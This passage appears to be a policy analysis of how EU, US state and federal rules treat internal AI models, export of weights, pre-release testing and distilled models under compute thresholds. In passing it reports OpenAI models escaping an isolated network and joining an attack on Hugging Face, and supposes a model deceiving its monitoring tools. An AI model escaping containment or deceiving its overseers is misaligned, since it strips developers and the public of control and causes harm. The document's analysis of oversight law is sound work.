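On 31 July, two days before it could enforce the rules, the Commission was talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. In August it sent information requests to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step that could lead to formal investigations.

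In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the breaches themselves. It had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. It also wanted to know whether the models had reached any organisation based in the EU.

By early December, OpenAI and Anthropic had replied to the requests, but the Commission had published no findings. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

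Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the research exemption. Lawyers had already questioned in October whether the Act covers such research. If the Commission fined either company on this theory, the company could challenge the fine, and a court would then have to decide how much internal work the Act covers.

The activity that OpenAI describes ended on 19 July, two weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers began. The companies could also argue that the Commission can't punish conduct from before August. A failure that continued afterwards, such as leaving a serious incident unreported, would be easier to pursue.

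### The case for leaving research alone

A safety regulator should want much of the work that AI companies do internally before release. OpenAI ran its tests to find out what its models could do and which safeguards they would need. If a rule had required a full safety report before the first test, OpenAI could not have written one, because the report would have depended on the test results.

Safety researchers also deliberately build models with a hidden goal or a harmful habit to test whether their methods can find or remove it. Such a model would fail an ordinary risk assessment by design. Kwon and Casper want better oversight of internal models, but they also warn that badly scoped rules could burden legitimate research and discourage useful experiments. A company that had to document every version it trained might train fewer for safety work, which brings in no direct revenue.

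Research that is exempt from the AI Act is still subject to other laws. After the Hugging Face breach, 15 American states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general then sent it a subpoena. These measures come after the damage, but the prospect of them gives companies a reason to be careful.

The argument for exempting research rests on a weak assumption, that researchers keep their experiments contained. Pistillo suggests that EU chemicals law may be more lenient toward laboratory research partly because controlled conditions limit the harm from an accident. OpenAI had tried to isolate its models, but the isolation failed and the company's best monitoring was not running. The argument is much stronger for a small model with a planted fault than for one of a company's most capable models with tools and a possible route to the internet.

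OpenAI has since adopted a roughly similar threshold of its own. It now requires monitoring of the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in all training and testing with tools. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI says its wider response to the breach has cost a good deal and delayed its research. Even so, a legal duty limited to containing the most capable models would probably burden researchers much less than a model report for every experiment, and it would not restrict what they may study.

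## State laws and bills that define deployment as third-party access

California's and New York's AI safety laws explicitly mention internal use, so readers don't have to infer it from a recital. Both laws define "deploying" a model as giving a third party access to it, but several important duties apply whether or not the developer deploys the model.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the original provisions with a text that copies much of California's act word for word.

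Both laws cover a *frontier model*, one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting any later training by the developer. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a *frontier developer*. A *large frontier developer* also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue.

### Duties with and without deployment

Under SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. "Use" covers an API as well as a download. Giving access mainly for developing or evaluating the model doesn't count. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition and exception.

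One of a developer's main duties is to publish a *transparency report* on its website on or before the day it deploys a new frontier model. Every frontier developer must state the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. Large frontier developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. *Catastrophic risk* means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without human supervision, or escaping human control.

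A large frontier developer has three other duties even if it never releases anything:

- It must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to explain how the company protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.
- It must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California's summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), and New York's will go to an office in the Department of Financial Services.
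- It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them in California, and within 72 hours of having good reason to believe they happened in New York. Smaller frontier developers have this duty too.

### One model in 2027

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue develops a model at its offices in California and New York. It finishes training in January 2027, lets its staff use the model from 1 March, gives twelve software companies access on 1 June and opens it to the public in September.

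| 2027 | What the company does | What the public gets | What the two states get in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Finishes training | The company's general framework, but nothing about this model | Nothing about this model |
| March | Lets staff use it | Nothing new | A summary of any assessment of internal-use risk, with the next quarterly batch |
| June | Gives partners access | A transparency report on the model | Further quarterly summaries |
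| September | Opens it to everyone | A new report only if the company has substantially modified the model | Further quarterly summaries |

The company has to be registered in New York by January, but the registration doesn't list its models. If a thief copies the weights that month, the company has to report the theft as a critical incident only if the theft leads to death or injury.

If the company sends its summaries at the end of February, May, August and November, the states may not learn about the staff's use of the model until 31 May, a day before the partners get access. The company would have to report an incident sooner. If it discovers on 10 April that the model has been deceiving its monitoring tools in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, it must notify New York by 13 April and California by 25 April, even though nobody outside the company has used the model.

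In June, whether the company must publish a transparency report depends on how the partners use the model. If they use it to find flaws in their own software, the company has deployed it and must publish the report, even though only twelve companies have access. If they mainly test the model for faults, the company can wait. Many early-access programmes involve both uses, and the laws don't specify whose purpose counts when the developer wants feedback and the partners want to get work done.

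The September launch might not require any new document. The model has many more users by then, but the company has already deployed it and published a report, and the laws require another report only for a "substantially modified" version. However, the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk might require the company to correct any statement in the June report that was based on the model having twelve trustworthy users.

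### What the company decides for itself

Kwon and Casper criticise both laws for not defining "extensively". The laws require a company's framework to cover how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". The company in the example could skip that review by saying that 300 engineers using the model every day in March is still a limited trial.

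The lack of a definition for "extensive" internal use matters less than Kwon and Casper suggest, because SB 53's other internal-use provisions don't use the word. The framework must explain how the company manages risk from any internal use, and the requirement for quarterly summaries has no minimum level of use either. In an earlier explanation of SB 53, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) says that before extensive internal use, the framework must explain why the company thinks its safeguards are adequate. The statute only requires the company to describe how it will review those safeguards and then follow that description.

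The company also decides what counts as a substantial modification. Its framework must explain how it decides, so outsiders can criticise the test. But if the framework counts only a new pre-training run, the company could spend the summer training the June model to be much better at hacking and publish nothing in September about the change. The attorney general could take the company to court for ignoring its own test, but the laws don't specify how strict the test has to be.

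The summaries are the weakest part of the internal-use rules, because a company could summarize a 200-page assessment in two pages. Neither law specifies what a summary must contain or gives the state a way to check it against the underlying tests. A materially false summary would break the law, but the state could act only if someone noticed it was false. California protects employees who report serious dangers and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. Kwon and Casper note that New York's law has no equivalent.

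New York's office can strengthen these rules without new legislation. It may issue regulations to implement the law and consider requiring more information from developers. A company also needs the office's agreement to replace the quarterly schedule, whereas in California it can choose any reasonable schedule and need only inform Cal OES.

### Companies with little revenue

The revenue threshold creates another gap in the internal-use duties. Suppose a start-up raises $3 billion from investors, trains a model past 10^26 FLOP and uses it only for its own research. It has no sales, so it isn't a large frontier developer and doesn't need to have a framework, send summaries or register in New York. It must still report critical incidents, but New York's penalties for failing to do so apply only to large developers.

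An established company couldn't use this gap by moving its research into a subsidiary, because affiliates' revenue counts toward the $500 million threshold. But an AI company without rich affiliates usually passes that threshold by selling access to models, so the duties for internal models still depend indirectly on release. California could fix this by measuring spending as well as revenue. Its Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027, and annually after that, whether to change the definitions so that "large frontier developer" covers well-resourced developers.

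### Registration in New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 requires no registration, so the state has to work out which companies the law covers. In New York, a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, so development alone triggers the requirement. The company must disclose its name, addresses, main owners and contacts, renew the statement every two years, and pay a share of the state's costs of running the scheme.

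New York learns from registration which companies to question, but not which models to ask about. The fine for failing to register is $1,000 a day plus the unpaid share of costs. A year of daily fines would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to register. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of other requirements and up to $3 million for each later one. In California the maximum is $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

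Illinois's governor signed a similar law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. The engrossed bill, the version that passed the state senate, defines "deploy" as third-party access, as the other two laws do, and widens the exception to include access for research. The act's registration rule uses "develop, deploy, or operate", much as New York's does, so reports that development is a trigger are correct only for registration. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but some duties, including the audits, start a year later, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

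The more important difference is that Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. It is the first state to do so, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Under the engrossed bill, the auditor can see unredacted documents and anything else reasonably necessary to check compliance, including with the internal-use rules. An auditor could therefore compare the two-page summary with the two-hundred-page assessment, although the state would get only a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

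A draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits starting in 2030, according to a July 2025 State Assembly analysis, but the final law left them out. A bill introduced in the New York State Senate in May 2026 would add outside verification to the RAISE Act.

### The federal bill

Members of Congress introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. According to Kwon and Casper, the act would require developers of advanced AI systems to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme. The department could ask for their code, training data and weights, whether or not they had released anything.

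The penalty is narrower than the duty. The bill bans a developer that hasn't complied from deploying the system, and defines deployment as releasing the system or providing access to it "outside the custody of the developer". If the company in the example refused to hand over its weights in March, it could keep using the model internally but couldn't lawfully give its partners access in June.

The ban would put pressure on any company that planned to release its model, because a refusal in March could cost it months of sales, but none on a developer that never meant to release one, as with OpenAI's Internal Model 1. The bill was still a proposal when Kwon and Casper wrote about it in January 2026. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

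### What SB 53 has produced so far

The Hugging Face breach was an obvious test of SB 53, because OpenAI is a Californian company and the law had been in force for half a year. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), a story for the local news site Mission Local, reports that about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a state hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

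SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- tampering with or theft of weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls.

OpenAI lost control of its models, but there were no reports that anyone was hurt, and the damage seems to have been far below $1 billion.

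The fourth kind doesn't require injury, so it is the only one that might have applied. The models got around OpenAI's controls, but breaking out of an isolated network isn't necessarily deception. OpenAI would have had to report it only if the behaviour also showed a material increase in catastrophic risk. Snow's answer is a reasonable reading of the law, though not the only possible one.

The definition of deployment did not affect this result, because the incident rules cover unreleased models and the same breach by a publicly sold model would have failed the same tests. The legislature chose the stricter standard late in the process. A September 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly says that amendments had limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm".

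Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which once opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. OpenAI wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, defined narrowly as behaviour that could get a model past another organisation's security and put that organisation's private data at risk. If California also required reports of such behaviour, the new definition would probably have a greater effect than the extension to training, because it would cover a break-in that injured nobody.

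In the best-known complaint under SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3 Codex. The group's founder told Fortune (2026) that the law requires companies to do little more than choose their own safety plan and be honest about following it. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

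The quarterly summaries are much harder to judge. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page explains how companies can submit them confidentially, and SB 53 exempts them from public-records requests. They may have given Cal OES useful warnings or contained almost nothing. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) says the law is meant to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy, and that California still needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

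New York has no results yet but is preparing to enforce its law. Spangler (2026) reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that the office made this hire in September. In November, the office opened registration and the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

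From January 2027, Cal OES must publish an annual report with anonymised information about the critical incidents it has reviewed. SB 53 doesn't require the report to include anything about the internal-use summaries, not even the number of companies that sent one.

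## US federal controls on exporting weights and testing closed models

California, New York and Illinois treat both API access and downloads as deployment, but federal officials have twice written controls that depend on how a developer delivers its model. In January 2025 the government issued a rule, never enforced, that required a licence to send closed weights abroad. Since June 2026 it has asked developers of the strongest closed models to let it test those models before release. Both controls leave out American models with published weights.

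### The licence for closed weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which goods, software and technology need an export licence. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, dealt mostly with advanced chips. It also created a category for the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 FLOP or more.

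A developer would have needed a licence to send such weights to any country, and for most countries BIS would normally have refused one. But companies based in the United States or in 18 other places, including Canada, Germany and Japan, could have received them without a licence if they met security conditions and did not keep the weights in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

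BIS had two main reasons for controlling weights. Anyone who holds the weights can more easily remove the safeguards that stop a chatbot or an API from helping with, for example, a chemical weapon. And someone who steals the weights once can copy them and send them anywhere. API customers never receive the weights, so the rule imposed "no new restrictions" on APIs.

That makes sense if the concern is that models will be stolen or altered. But BIS also listed cyberattacks and mass surveillance among the dangers, and a foreign government could try to use a hosted model for either. The rule relied on developers' safeguards to prevent this. It also did not address customers who copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

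BIS did not control published weights. It knew of no open-weight model trained with enough computation to meet the control's threshold, and it judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It also thought that, for the time being, the benefits of open models outweighed their risks. For example, small companies had built some of the leading translation apps on open models, and independent researchers could study the models' safety.

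An American developer that had trained a closed model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP would have needed a licence to send one copy of the weights to a hospital group in Brazil, and BIS would probably have refused it. The developer would not have needed a licence to sell the hospitals API access, or to post the weights online for everyone, including the armed forces of embargoed countries. The exclusion for published weights was less reckless than it sounds, because few developers would give away such a valuable file to avoid applying for a licence.

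The rule also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, on the grounds that nobody would bother to steal it. If a Chinese company had published a model as capable as an American one trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, American developers could have exported the weights of closed models trained with less compute. The threshold would have risen whenever the best open model improved, regardless of who made it.

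Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). BIS formally removed most of the rule, including the category for weights, on 19 November 2026. Because the rule was not enforced, nobody knows how developers would have responded to it.

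### Remote use and the meaning of "export"

In 2009 BIS advised that providing computing power over a network is not subject to the export rules, and it confirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that BIS took a similar view of software. If people abroad use a company's program on an American server, no export occurs as long as they can't download it and don't receive its code, a licence key or controlled technology.

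A foreign customer who uses a model through an API fits this description well, because the customer sends a request and gets text back while the weights stay where they are. An answer could itself be controlled technology if it contained, for example, restricted details of a missile, but most answers would not be. The GPL does not require someone who only hosts a program to share its source code, for much the same reason that users never receive a copy.

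The same question arose earlier with chips, where more money was at stake. A Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could rent time on them in another country. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) quotes Congressman Josh Gottheimer complaining about adversaries "simply renting what they can't buy". The Cloud Security Act, which he and a Republican colleague introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department.

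An earlier bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would go further and give the Commerce Department explicit power over remote use of controlled items by foreign adversaries. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has meanwhile used its existing powers to address part of the same issue. Its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes a rule meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the chip controls. The rule took effect on 19 November, the same day BIS removed the category for weights.

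An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides a lot of computing power to companies based in Macau or an embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, which is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At typical efficiency, training a model with 10^26 FLOP on that many chips would take around ten years, so the rule covers customers much smaller than a leading AI developer.

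If a data centre in Norway orders 2,000 H100s and plans to rent 1,000 of them to a company in Shanghai, an exporter that knows this needs a licence. The exporter wouldn't need one under this rule if the data centre planned to rent only 500 to Chinese customers. BIS counts linked data centres together, so the operator can't avoid the rule by splitting the work between two sites that run as one network. According to Morrison Foerster, the control also applies if the use changes later. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

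The rule considers who uses the chips, but a chip must still move to or within a foreign country to trigger it. A data centre in Virginia that rents its chips to the company in Shanghai exports nothing, so it seems to remain outside the rule. The Remote Access Security Act would matter most in such cases. The rule also leaves the position of hosted models mostly unchanged. A Chinese customer that sends questions to an American model is buying answers, which would be hard to describe as renting 760 chips unless the customer were very large. Wiley concludes that the new rule narrows the older position on remote access without fully overturning it.

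### The June 2026 order and the suspension of Fable and Mythos

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It asks AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). This period comes before the developer shares the model even with other trusted partners, so the request also covers gated releases like that of Mythos Preview, but presumably not models that never leave the company.

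The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a model's launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). It expressly may not be used to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable to the public three days earlier. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, reports that the government cited a claimed jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) and ordered both models offline worldwide. The Brennan Center (2026), a New York law and policy institute, describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable. Both descriptions could be right, because a company that can't check every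 user's nationality can obey such a ban only by shutting everyone out. The controls on Fable had ended by early August.

The legal basis is harder to explain. Export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which would account for a ban based on nationality. But BIS's published view is that using a hosted program from abroad is not an export. The diffusion rule's category for weights still formally existed in June 2026, but it covered transfers of weights, and BIS had written that it did not apply to APIs.

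The Commerce Department can also tell a single company that particular exports need a licence, as it has done with chipmakers. Such a notice would explain how the department acted so fast, but it would still have had to treat access to the model as an export. If it did, its view of exports in June was much wider than BIS's long-standing advice supports, and the November rule on chips did not apply that view to everyone else.

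### What "voluntary" means in practice

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argues that the order and the suspension together amount to a licensing system. His best evidence is OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June, two weeks after the suspension. OpenAI said the government had asked for the limited launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release.

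OpenAI waited for the review, though it had no legal duty to. Industry executives told the Wall Street Journal that skipping it would be risky, particularly if someone found a safety problem afterwards.

Conner goes too far in treating the suspension as punishment for failing to cooperate. The government's reported reason was a jailbreak, and it might have acted on that even if Anthropic had submitted the model for the full 30 days. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. His stronger complaints are that companies can't know how to avoid the same treatment, and that the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military contracts.

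The framework that was supposed to set out the details is secret. An official said in early August that it was complete (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House had still not published it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) or by 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers.

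Most of what outsiders know about the framework's scope comes from *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report based on accounts from people familiar with the matter. The framework asks American companies to submit closed models whose benchmark results are state of the art in cybersecurity and hacking, and it exempts American open-weight models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google will probably have to take part, while Meta and SpaceX might not. The companies and the White House could also disagree about what counts as state of the art.

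### Reasons for exempting open models

The administration hasn't explained the exemption in a public document. Ramkumar presents the framework as an attempt to make AI safe without slowing innovation, which fits the administration's earlier policy. Its 2025 AI Action Plan called for more investment in open models, as Just Security notes.

Competition with China is another likely reason. Companies around the world can build on Chinese open models for free, and the administration would like them to have an American alternative. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), written before the exemption became public, warned that limits on releasing American models could hand Chinese rivals a victory. That argument applies to closed models too, but a delay is a bigger problem for an open model, because its main advantage may be that it is new and free.

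The government may also want to avoid a dispute over free speech. Vagle (2026) writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution. If they do, requiring approval before publication would be much harder to defend than setting a condition on selling a service. A voluntary test carries less legal risk, but the risk grows the more the test works like a licence.

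The main objection is that the exemption covers the models for which testing before release is most useful, because their developers can't fix or withdraw them afterwards. In June, before the exemption, CEPS made the related argument that a closed developer's restraint helps only until an open model catches up, because people can then run the open model without safeguards. By contrast, the EU's exemption for open models doesn't cover those with systemic risk.

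A supporter of testing closed models could argue that the government doesn't need to test every model to learn which dangerous abilities to expect. If closed models reach a dangerous ability first, testing them gives hospitals, banks and software companies time to fix their weaknesses before an open model can exploit them. This is a good argument if open models do reach the ability later and these organizations hear about the test results in time.

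### Opposite incentives

The two regimes treat the same American model very differently. The table shows how each would treat a model that was trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and is better at hacking than any earlier model, if BIS had enforced the 2025 rule.

| What the developer does | Weights rule of 2025 | Testing framework of 2026, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Sells access through an API | No licence | Government asks to test it first |
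| Sends a private copy to a Canadian company | No licence if the company meets security conditions | Government asks to test it first |
| Sends a private copy to a Brazilian company | Licence, normally refused | Government asks to test it first |
| Publishes the weights | No licence | Exempt |
| Lets only its own staff use it | No licence | Apparently nothing to submit |

The weights rule would have given developers a reason to serve most foreign customers through an API. Most developers already did so for commercial reasons, so a later rise in API sales would have been weak evidence that they were avoiding the rule. Offering private copies in Canada but only API access in Brazil would have been stronger evidence.

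The testing framework instead favors publication, which saves a company up to 30 days. That matters in an industry where a lead may last only a few months. But a company that published its best model would let competitors sell the same model more cheaply for as long as anyone wanted it, so Anthropic and OpenAI are unlikely to publish theirs just to save a month.

The exemption is more likely to influence companies that make money in other ways. Nvidia, for example, publishes open models but mainly sells the chips that run them. Such a company loses little by publishing, and the exemption removes one reason to hesitate. The exemption might also sway a company that is undecided between an open and a closed release, but its lawyers would have to trust an exemption they know mostly from meetings and newspaper reports.

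### How far behind the open models are

The exemption matters less if open models are well behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed model available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the research group Epoch AI (October 2026) put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

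Epoch AI's figure is more relevant because the framework selects models by their hacking ability. A model six months behind isn't state of the art, so the government would have no reason to ask for it even without the exemption. If American open models trail Chinese ones by three months in hacking, as they do in general capability, they are nine or ten months behind the best closed models. The exemption therefore leaves out very little at the moment, though it would leave out a great deal if an American company published a model that matched the best closed ones.

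The more serious gap is that "state of the art" depends on how a model compares with its rivals, not on how much harm it could do. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general sale in April 2026. If open models trail closed ones by six to seven months, an open model with similar hacking skills would appear in October or November, and an equivalent of the models that the government suspended in June would follow in December or January. These dates are rough, since the lag is an average and varies with the test. By then the closed developers would have better models, so the open model would no longer count as state of the art even though it could do what had alarmed the government.

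That open model would probably be Chinese. The framework asks only American companies for their models, so ending the exemption would add Ergo and leave out Kimi. American officials can download a Chinese model and test it on the day it appears, but they can't ask for changes first or have it withdrawn. CEPS gives the example of Italy, which banned the Chinese company DeepSeek's app within 72 hours in January 2025, but anyone could still download the weights.

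The same lag would have weakened the 2025 weights rule, which exempted closed models weaker than the best open one. Because Kimi is only about three months behind in general ability, a new American model would have needed an export licence for about three months. After that, BIS would have let the developer send the weights to Brazil without one.

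## Distilled models and training-compute thresholds

The 2025 export rule, the EU AI Act and the state laws all use training compute to identify the most dangerous models. A company can't get under such a threshold by changing how it delivers a model, but it might by using distillation. It would train a large *teacher* model, use the teacher's outputs to train a smaller *student*, and sell only the student. The student can have much of the teacher's ability for a fraction of the compute.

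Leading developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Each token takes about two operations for every active parameter (a weight the model uses for that token), so a student with 30 billion active parameters needs about 3% as much compute per token as a teacher with a trillion. Most distillation is therefore probably meant to cut costs rather than to avoid the rules.

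### Learning from text or from probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and then picks one. If the text so far is "The doctor prescribed", a teacher model might give "antibiotics" 60%, "steroids" 25%, and tiny probabilities to thousands of other tokens.

The simpler way to distil a model uses only the text it writes. The developer collects the teacher's answers and trains the student to predict them, as it would with text from a website. If the teacher wrote "antibiotics", the student learns that this word fits, but it doesn't learn from that sentence whether "steroids" would also fit.

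The other way to distill a model uses the teacher's full output probabilities. The developer adjusts the student's weights until its probabilities come close to the teacher's, so even a single sentence trains the student on how the teacher ranks every possible next word. The teacher doesn't have to generate any text, because the developer can run it on existing text, such as a textbook, and record its probabilities at each position. A developer that holds the teacher's weights can always get these probabilities, whereas API customers mostly receive text.

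### What the Commission counts

The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies to a model's *cumulative* training compute. According to a recital, this includes compute used to generate synthetic data (data written by a model). Under the annex to the European Commission's guidelines, a developer should generally count all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

If a developer trains a student model on text that a teacher model generated and that the public can't obtain, it must count the compute used to generate that text, including any samples it discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100, because it needed them to find the 10.

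The developer need not count the compute used to train "parent model(s) used in distillation". The total therefore includes the compute used to run the teacher model but not the much larger amount used to train it.

The annex also excludes publicly accessible synthetic data, because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. It excludes failed data-generation experiments whose results the developer discards, which is hard to reconcile with the rule that counts samples discarded during selection. A developer that generates ten batches of text and keeps one could describe the other nine as either part of a selection or failed experiments.

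The Commission uses a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, to identify general-purpose models. This threshold uses a different measure: the developer counts only compute that directly updates the model's weights, so the compute the teacher model used to generate text doesn't count.

### A student under the threshold

Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 10^12 active parameters, using 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and never releases it. That is twenty times the EU threshold. The developer then trains a student with 3 × 10^10 parameters on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens. The Commission's formula for the compute used to train many large language models is

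C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For the student this gives 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

The teacher generated 10^12 of the student's training tokens, or about one in fifteen. At two operations per parameter, generating each token took 2 × 10^12 FLOP, so generating all of them took 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The student's total is 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the threshold. If the developer also had to count the teacher's training, the total would be more than twenty times the threshold.

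The result changes if the developer discards most of the teacher's output. If it discards nine samples in ten, the teacher has to write 10^13 tokens to yield 10^12 good ones. That takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the student crosses the threshold because of text it was not trained on. With these figures, the teacher can write about 3.65 × 10^12 tokens before the total reaches 10^25 FLOP, so the developer can discard up to about 73% of those tokens.

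| How the developer makes the student | Teacher compute counted (FLOP) | Student's total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher writes 10^12 tokens and the developer keeps them all | 2 × 10^24 | 4.7 × 10^24 |
| The teacher writes 10^13 tokens and the developer keeps a tenth | 2 × 10^25 | 2.27 × 10^25 |
| The same, but the developer publishes the text it keeps | Probably none | 2.7 × 10^24 |
| The teacher gives its probabilities for all 1.5 × 10^13 tokens | 3 × 10^25, if this counts | 3.27 × 10^25 |
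| The student starts from part of the teacher's weights and trains on 10^12 teacher tokens | 2.02 × 10^26 | About 2.05 × 10^26 |

In the third row, a developer could exploit the exclusion for public data by publishing the teacher's text before using it, which would bring the student back under the threshold. Few developers would want to do this, since any competitor could train on the same text, but a developer that already publishes its models might not mind.

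In the fourth row, the teacher processes the student's entire training text and produces probabilities for it. The annex doesn't mention this compute, but it probably counts, because it contributes to the student's capabilities and the general rule covers all such compute. The exclusion for parent models covers only the compute used to train them. The probabilities are arguably also synthetic data, though the Commission's example involves samples of text. If this compute counts, a developer that wants to stay under the threshold has a reason to distil from text, or to collect probabilities for only a small part of the training data.

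The last row differs because the student inherits some of the teacher's weights. When a developer builds a model from existing weights, the annex requires the developer to count the compute used to train those weights. Two students of the same size and ability could therefore have compute totals that differ by a factor of more than forty, depending on whether training started from random weights or from some of the teacher's weights.

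All these totals are estimates. The Commission asks for figures accurate to within 30%, so a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 in good faith may have used 1.04 × 10^25.

### Whether the student is a separate model

The sum matters only if the student is a separate model. In paragraph 23 of the guidelines, the Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. It therefore treats everything a developer does after a large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. If the student is a later stage of the teacher, it has systemic risk because the teacher does, regardless of its own compute total.

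That reading works well for some student models. If a developer removes a third of a finished model's weights and uses distillation to recover the lost performance, the developer has done no new pre-training run, and the smaller model looks like a stage in the larger one's lifecycle.

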